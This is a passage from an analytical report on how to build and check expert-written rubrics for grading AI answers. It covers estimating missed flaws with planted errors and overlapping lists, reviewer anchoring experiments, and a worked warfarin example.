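Planted errors give a direct estimate of $d$. Suppose a project inserts 20 known flaws into its drafts and the reviewer finds 8 of them, so the estimated detection rate is $8/20 = 0.4$. The reviewer also corrects 12 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the drafts contained about

$$\frac{12}{0.4} = 30$$

real flaws, of which 18 remain.

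With 20 planted errors, this estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 0.22 to 0.61, which puts the number of real flaws between roughly 20 and 55. Luck also affects how many real flaws the reviewer happened to catch, and allowing for this widens the range to about 15 to 60. If the project planted 80 errors and the reviewer found 32, the range of 20 to 55 would narrow to about 24 to 40. Eighty planted errors would be too many for one rubric, but a project could spread them over many rubrics.

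Even a perfect result on a small test is uncertain. An independent clinician who was shown 12 errors from the scribe audit agreed with all of them, and Fox and colleagues give a confidence interval of 75.8% to 100% for that agreement. By the same calculation, a reviewer who finds all 12 planted errors might still miss almost a quarter of the real ones.

The method depends on several assumptions:

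- Planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier, the project will overestimate $d$ and underestimate how many flaws remain.
- The reviewer works as usual. Someone who knows there are planted errors may search harder than on an ordinary day.
- Somebody can tell real corrections from style edits. If 6 of the 12 "corrections" were matters of taste, the estimate falls from 30 to 15.
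- The planted errors don't cause the reviewer to miss real ones, for instance by making them feel they have found enough.

The project must also remove any planted errors that the reviewer missed before anyone uses the rubric.

The assumption about difficulty is the hardest to satisfy. As the emissions experiment showed, people catch some types of error far more often than others, so a single detection rate can hide a large difference. Suppose the 20 planted flaws are 10 wrong facts, of which the reviewer finds 7, and 10 criteria that combine two requirements, of which the reviewer finds 1. If the 12 real corrections are 9 wrong facts and 3 combined requirements, the estimated totals are $9/0.7 \approx 13$ and $3/0.1 = 30$. Together they make 43, whereas the pooled detection rate of 8/20 gives $12/0.4 = 30$. A rate based on one success in ten is very uncertain, so the project should plant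 more combined requirements.

People who invent difficult cases may also misjudge what is difficult. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 consultations with traps meant to make scribes err. Confirmed errors appeared in 18% of the notes from these consultations, compared with 43% of the notes from recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors. The two sets differed in other ways, and the traps were designed for software, not human reviewers. Even so, a project would do better to plant real errors that experts have found in earlier drafts than to invent new ones.

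A project can test for omissions in a similar way by removing criteria that experts have already agreed are important. Suppose it removes 10 from a set of drafts and the reviewer restores 3, a detection rate of 0.3. If the reviewer also adds 6 important criteria that the model left out, the drafts originally lacked about $6/0.3 = 20$, and about 14 are still missing. This estimate is accurate only if the removed criteria are as hard to think of as the ones the model omitted. They may well be easier, since experts had already thought of them.

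### Estimating gaps from independent lists

Comparing two lists written separately can also show how many important criteria are missing, even when nobody knows the full set. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from how many marked animals turn up in a later catch.

Suppose one doctor writes 12 criteria for a question and another writes 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second doctor has listed half of the first doctor's 12 criteria. If this doctor lists about half of everything that matters, then 10 criteria are half of the total, which must be about 20. In general, with lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ criteria that share $m$,

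$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together, the doctors found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different criteria, so about 4 are missing from both lists. The standard error is about 3, so the true total could easily be from 16 to 25.

Now suppose both doctors edited the same machine draft. They again finish with 12 and 10 criteria, but 9 are shared because many came from the draft. The estimate falls to $12 \times 10 / 9 \approx 13$. The doctors have found 13 different criteria between them, so the combined list looks complete, but it is still missing 7 of the 20 criteria that matter for the question.

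The method therefore requires independent lists. Doctors can lose that independence even without a shared draft, since two who trained at the same hospital may overlook the same subjects. The method also assumes that all criteria are equally easy to think of, which is rarely true. Shared gaps and unequal difficulty both make a list look more complete than it is. To see the effect of unequal difficulty, suppose that 10 of the 20 important criteria are obvious, so that each doctor has a 90% chance of listing each one, and the other 10 are obscure, with a 20% chance each. On average, each doctor lists 11 criteria and they share 8.5. The estimate is then $11 \times 11 / 8.5 \approx 14$, well below the true 20, even though the doctors worked separately.

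Other mistakes raise the estimate. If one doctor writes "asks about alcohol", the other writes "checks for heavy drinking", and nobody recognises them as the same criterion, the count of shared criteria will be too low and the estimated total too high. Criteria that don't matter have the same effect, because each doctor's personal favourites rarely appear on the other's list.

The policy experts who listed interview topics show how large this problem can be. The unaided pair listed 14 and 21 topics and had 8 in common, which implies a total of about 37, but the final agreed list had only 20. One unaided expert used very specific labels, which left many topics without an exact match. The aided pair listed 14 and 12 topics and had 6 in common, which implies a total of 28. They shared half of the shorter list, slightly less than the unaided pair's 8 of 14, so working from the same draft doesn't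 always produce more overlap.

The speech-recognition study provides a cleaner example because its annotators were looking for definite errors. Two people independently compared 33 notes with the correct transcripts. Together they found 329 errors, but only 171 were on both lists. If each found about 250, the estimated total is $250 \times 250 / 171 \approx 365$, which leaves about 36 errors that neither found. An uneven split would give a lower estimate, but the true number is probably higher because some errors were harder to spot than others. Of the 158 errors that only one annotator found, 126 were minor changes to ordinary words and 32 involved clinical information.

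Using a second model to write the second list would be cheaper than paying another expert. Drafts from different models vary. In research that *For the record* reviews, only 35.8% of statements were consistent across different scribes' notes of the same visit. But models may still miss the same things, and overlap between their drafts would then make the coverage look better than it is.

The estimate gives the number of missing criteria but doesn't identify them. If the estimated number is large, the project team still has to ask someone else to look for them.

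### What heavy editing and long reviews can add

A high edit rate is also ambiguous. It shows that the reviewer didn't simply approve everything, but not that the changes were improvements. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a system that interviewed actors playing patients in 60 cases and drafted a note and a message for a physician to edit and approve. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians did the same for those cases, and the reviewing physicians did not know who had written each draft.

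The reviewers thought that, on average, 40% of the sections needed edits that were probably clinically relevant. Independent physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after editing. Edits to the AI's drafts improved diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Edits to the less experienced physicians' drafts improved it in 12.

The AI's drafts probably left less to improve, since the system's first diagnosis was correct in about 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the less experienced physicians. The reviewers also had other aims, such as shortening the notes or telling patients when to seek urgent help, which a rating of diagnostic quality would not count as improvements. But the result shows that reviewers can make many edits they believe are important and still leave a good draft slightly worse. In the formula, these are edits to sound items, and $s$ includes harmful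 changes as well as harmless ones.

Review times have a similar weakness. The reviewers took slightly longer over the AI's drafts than over the human ones, probably because the AI's notes were longer. Zhou and colleagues measured review time from the note's return to the physician until the signature. The median was over 23 hours and the longest was 146 days, so nobody was reading for most of that time. Even a record of active screen time can't show whether a reviewer was thinking about missing criteria or correcting punctuation.

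Very short times are more informative. A rubric with 30 criteria of 20 words each has 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A specialist who approves it after 30 seconds can't have read it all carefully, unless they had already seen it elsewhere. A project can use review times to identify reviews that were too quick, but not to confirm that slower ones were careful.

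An edit log is also more useful when the project has an independent estimate of how often drafts are flawed. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as the Davis physicians reported, the chance that 100 randomly chosen drafts contain none is about 0.4%. A physician who signed 100 in a row without changes would almost certainly have let a serious error through. The chance that 11 drafts contain none is about 55%, so a short run of unedited drafts is weak evidence of carelessness. The four Irvine clinicians with no measured changes each had at least 11 note sections. Nobody can say whether they were careless without knowing how many sections they had and how often those drafts were wrong.

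## Tests of ways to keep the specialist's own judgement

Some researchers have tried changing the review procedure to encourage specialists to think independently, since an edit log can't show whether they did. The simplest change is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 adults in an online experiment three criminal cases with witness statements. Participants judged whether the probability of guilt was low, medium or high, with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave their own judgement before seeing the system's assessment, which they then confirmed or changed. The other group saw the system's assessment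 and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgement.

| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first clearly improved people's own judgements, but much of the benefit disappeared once they saw the wrong assessment. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before seeing it and 32 were right afterwards. The remaining difference between the groups (43.2% right against 34.2%) was not statistically significant.

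Only 25 of the 150 participants in this experiment adopted the AI's wrong assessment. Another 67 chose "medium", partway between the statements and the AI's assessment, which looks more like anchoring than blind trust. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites the experiment as evidence that people blindly agree with a machine, but the results don't fit that description well.

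A second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI's assessment was wrong in three of them. This time people gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, those who judged first rated guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the wrong assessment. But this advantage had almost vanished after both groups responded to the AI, when 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the other group were right on all three of those cases.

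*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 48 physicians and final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but set it to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, and finally none. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds.

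On the last ten sounds, people who decided first got 52% of their final answers correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap is less than two standard errors, so it may be chance, but there was no sign that deciding first helped. The unaided accuracy of those who decided first stayed about the same throughout, while their confidence in their unaided answers fell. Repeated disagreement with the AI seems to have made them doubt themselves, and they had some reason to, since they had been told it was 96% accurate.

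Both experiments required a single answer, so anyone who moved towards the AI's answer had to give up their own. A rubric can include both the doctor's criteria and the machine's, so a doctor who has already written "asks about liver problems" can keep it regardless of what the draft contains. Writing first may protect against missing criteria better than these results suggest, as long as the doctor's list is kept in the next step. It should protect less against accepting a wrong criterion that the doctor finds persuasive.

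How people are asked to respond may matter too. Agudo and colleagues had people confirm or change the AI's assessment, which made the AI's answer the default even for those who had just given their own answer. They suggest letting the person decide, using the AI for a second opinion, and having someone else settle any disagreement.

### Making reviewers stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions that were wrong a quarter of the time.

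In two ordinary designs, workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Other workers had no AI help.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
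| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Accuracy over all the questions barely changed, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. It could still be worthwhile for a rubric, because missing a dangerous criterion matters more than making a needless edit.

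Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. Having people decide first takes more effort than making them wait, and this experiment gives no evidence that it works better. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, and a 30-second pause is probably too short for someone to think through a whole rubric.

Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though the differences were not significant. Workers who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Specialists who are allowed to pick the review tool they like best could therefore choose one that makes them less careful.

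The benefit also depended on whether workers enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who do raised their rate of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%. Both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient alone.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used material much closer to a rubric. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-written lists of steps for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. One list contained a wrong step, another lacked an essential step and a third had irrelevant steps. The other two had no planted errors.

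Participants gave feedback under one of four conditions. One group had to state the assumption behind a step. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest flawed lists, and those who considered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between them was significant, but no group differed significantly from the control. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful. Overall mental effort was about the same in every condition.

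A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, although the assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw figures. It reverses the order of all four conditions, as well as the difference between lists with and without errors. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. If so, the assumptions exercise did help, but the published results are too inconsistent to rely on.

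The questions in both exercises were also about steps already in the list. Asking a doctor what assumptions lie behind "recommends ibuprofen" might lead them to consider the patient's other medicines and so notice the error. It's less obvious how a question about any of the four drafted criteria would lead them to consider the patient's liver. A better prompt for finding gaps might be "describe a reply that meets every criterion and could still harm her", but none of these experiments tested one like it.

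### Starting from real answers

Working without a draft is tiring. Dietz accepts that even highly trained experts become fatigued, judge inconsistently and miss important details. University of New Hampshire adds that grading answers independently is slow and tedious enough to make people disengage. Dietz's annotation tool tries to give experts some support without suggesting criteria to them:

1. The expert reads answers from several AI systems in random order, with the systems' names hidden. They highlight important passages or write notes. In an example about the avocado trade, the note is "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".
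2. A language model turns the highlight and note into a standard question that a grader can check, and the expert can edit the wording. The expert also marks the item as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. The expert clicks "Check Impact". A model finds passages in the answers that match the item and grades each match from 1 to 5. If the item matches too much or too little, the expert can reword it.
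4. Once a model has graded all the answers, the expert examines the resulting ranking of the systems. They can change the weights, look at one item at a time, and check that low-ranked answers really do lack useful information.

The preview would have helped the teaching experts who edited chatbot criteria but couldn't see what their changes did. It can show when a grader misreads a criterion. Wrong criteria should also be rarer, since every item starts with something the expert chose.

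Missing criteria remain a problem. If none of the answers includes a question about the patient's liver, there is no passage about it to highlight, so the expert has to notice the gap and write a note. Because AI systems also wrote the answers, reading them could anchor the expert on the subjects that models usually cover. In the final step, an expert who adjusts the weights until the ranking looks right can no longer use the rubric as an independent check on that impression.

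The model's rewording also needs checking. In the avocado example, the expert's note mentioned only crime, but the model wrote a single question about both crime and law enforcement, both of which appeared in the highlighted passage. A grader would have to decide how to score an answer that covered only one of them.

Dietz reports no comparative trial of this prototype, so the argument for it depends on anchoring research, including the experiments by Agudo and colleagues.

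### Turning experts' comments into criteria

In another approach, experts only comment on answers, and a model writes the criteria. Many specialists already give comments like these, for example when they mark a student's essay or correct a colleague's report.

In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer a rubric from drafts with comments attached to particular passages. The model then used the rubric to predict the comment on each passage. A judge model compared the predictions with the real comments, and the system revised the rubric where they differed, for instance by adding a missing concern or splitting a criterion that was too broad. It repeated this for ten rounds. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. One new criterion penalised literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

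In six fields, the researchers could compare the result with an existing reference rubric, using a language model to score it. Revision raised coverage of the reference criteria by an average of 1.17 points on a ten-point scale. It lowered precision by 0.19, where precision measures how well a rubric avoids inappropriate criteria. Coverage rose by 3.80 points in health but did not change in education.

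The comments in those six fields were synthetic, and the researchers had based them on the reference rubrics. The experiment shows that a model can recover criteria from comments that contain them, but not whether a busy doctor's comments would mention everything important. No one compared these rubrics with drafts that experts had edited.

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, collected comments from professionals on a much larger scale. They had 411 people with finance experience read sets of three AI answers to questions about companies, choose the best answer in each set, and write what they liked about it and what would improve it. The participants wrote 3,853 critiques of answers to 520 questions.

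Collecting these opinions was quick and cheap. Each participant received $15 for ten questions, so an average of 7.4 independent opinions on a question cost about $11, not counting recruitment and analysis. But 9.5% of the suggestions for improvement were blank, and another 23% had five words or fewer.

The resulting rubric has five broad dimensions: depth, clarity and brevity, structure, summaries and tables, and citations. These would apply to almost any business report. A similar process for medical answers might yield a criterion such as "gives complete safety advice" that doesn't mention the liver. Ling and colleagues looked for themes that recurred across many questions, so a project that kept each question's comments separate could get more specific criteria.

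The model that analysed the experts' comments also inferred expectations they had not stated, such as comparing a company with its competitors. Some of these may be good criteria, but once a model adds criteria, a project can no longer assume that they all came from experts, and someone has to check them like any other draft.

A blind trial with 100 more professionals tested rewritten answers. Answers that a model had revised using the experts' written comments scored 7.33 out of 10, compared with 6.87 for the originals. When the model was told only which version the experts preferred, its revisions scored 7.29, so the comments added little on average. The trial shows that expert feedback can improve answers, but it did not test whether the rubric covers what matters.

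Comments on real answers can expose both kinds of flaw. A doctor who sees a reply recommending ibuprofen will probably object, and one who sees paracetamol suggested without any questions may write "ask about her liver first". Whether the comments expose these flaws depends on which answers the project shows and how much effort the doctor puts in.

### Machine help after the expert has written

After an expert writes the criteria, a model can still help by polishing the wording, but *ResearchRubrics* gives a clear warning about this use. In that project, one person wrote each rubric, another reviewed it and worked through changes with the writer, and a third made a final check. The organisers kept language models out of this process, partly to avoid anchoring. They then tested what happened when a model added qualifications and examples to the finished criteria.

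The table gives the agreement between an automatic grader and human graders on whether answers met each criterion. The measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Source of the answers | Short criteria | With a few examples written by people | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Gemini | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
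| OpenAI | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

After the model expanded the criteria, the automatic grader agreed with the human graders not much more often than guessing would. The organisers think the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If the human graders used the original wording, as they probably did, the automatic grader was in effect applying a different rubric. The added text could have caused such a drop in agreement even if it was clear.

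This result concerns expansion that nobody corrected. Dietz's tool also has a model reword criteria, but the expert sees the new wording and can preview its effects. A project could probably use a model to flag criteria that combine two requirements, as long as the expert decides how to split them. The small gain from examples suggests that a few concrete cases help more than a longer description.

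Polishing does not help experts find missing criteria. The model's draft is more useful for that as a checklist that experts open after writing their own criteria, as the business students did with their master list of objectives. Writing first also gives experts something to compare the draft with, so they should notice when a drafted criterion contradicts one of their own.

### Warnings, flags and feedback

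Simpler measures keep the draft in place and try to make the reviewer more alert. The evidence on warnings is mixed. A prominent warning did little to help the analysts who labelled school plans, but in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced how much non-experts adopted an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. A small bonus didn't help the workers who checked emissions figures.

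A tool can also flag the suggestions in which a model has the least confidence. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in one of their ordinary designs, which displayed the AI's confidence when it was low. People did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Flags could still save time on a long rubric if they reliably identify bad criteria, but they won't help with missing ones.

Planted errors could train reviewers as well as measure their performance if the project shows them what they missed. Such feedback is clearly needed, since only 6 of the 48 participants who classified heart sounds reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, even though it was wrong every time by the end. No published experiment seems to have tested whether feedback would make specialists better at reviewing rubrics. It might teach them to find little beyond the kinds of error that the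 project tends to plant. Removing some criteria from the draft and revealing them afterwards would at least give specialists practice at looking for gaps.

### Combining lists written separately

Two experts who write separately can each include criteria the other misses. If each has a 60% chance of thinking of an important criterion, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will think of it 84% of the time. This method takes about twice as much expert time, and someone has to merge the lists.

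In the *ResearchRubrics* review process, the second and third people saw a list before forming their own view, so the process isn't a substitute. Group discussion can add topics that a draft lacks, as it did for the policy experts, but good ideas can also be lost while people agree on a joint list.

The merging rule should therefore keep a criterion that only one expert wrote unless somebody gives a reason to remove it. This makes omissions less likely, but it lengthens the rubric and may leave in a few bad criteria. Having a third person settle disputes, as Agudo and colleagues propose, would help remove the bad ones. There seems to be no experiment comparing the coverage of merged lists with that of edited drafts.

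### An illustration with the blood-thinner rubric

The following invented plan combines several of these ideas for the patient who takes warfarin and has a sore knee. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

The doctor first spends ten minutes with only the patient's question and writes three criteria:

- Warns her not to take ibuprofen unless her doctor agrees (8 points)
- Explains that warfarin makes bleeding more likely (2 points)
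- Asks about liver problems (4 points)

The doctor then opens the machine's draft. It recommends ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk, and tells her to check with a doctor or pharmacist and to use the lowest dose that works. To merge the two lists, the doctor starts from the handwritten one and adds items from the draft one at a time.

| Step | Flaws it could catch | Flaws it could leave |
|---|---|---|
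| Ten minutes of unaided writing | The missing liver question, and the low weight for ibuprofen | Anything the doctor forgets |
| Reading the draft | The doctor's own omissions, here the pharmacist and the lowest dose | Subjects missing from both lists |
| Merging | The ibuprofen error, because the two lists contradict each other, and duplicate criteria | A mistake that both lists share |

The merged rubric has five criteria worth 18 points. Reply A, which recommends ibuprofen, earns 4 points (22%), 3 for mentioning the pharmacist and 1 for the lowest dose. Reply B, which suggests paracetamol but doesn't ask about her liver, earns 14 points (78%). Under the original draft, Reply A scored 80% and Reply B scored 60%.

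Neither list mentions heavy drinking, so a reply that asks about her liver but not about alcohol would still get full marks if it met the other criteria. The doctor might notice the omission by reading such a reply and looking for anything wrong that the criteria missed, or a second doctor's list might include alcohol.

The plan also fails if ten minutes isn't enough for the doctor to think of the liver question. At the rate Shah and colleagues used, the unaided writing costs about $17 per rubric, although less time spent editing may offset some of that.
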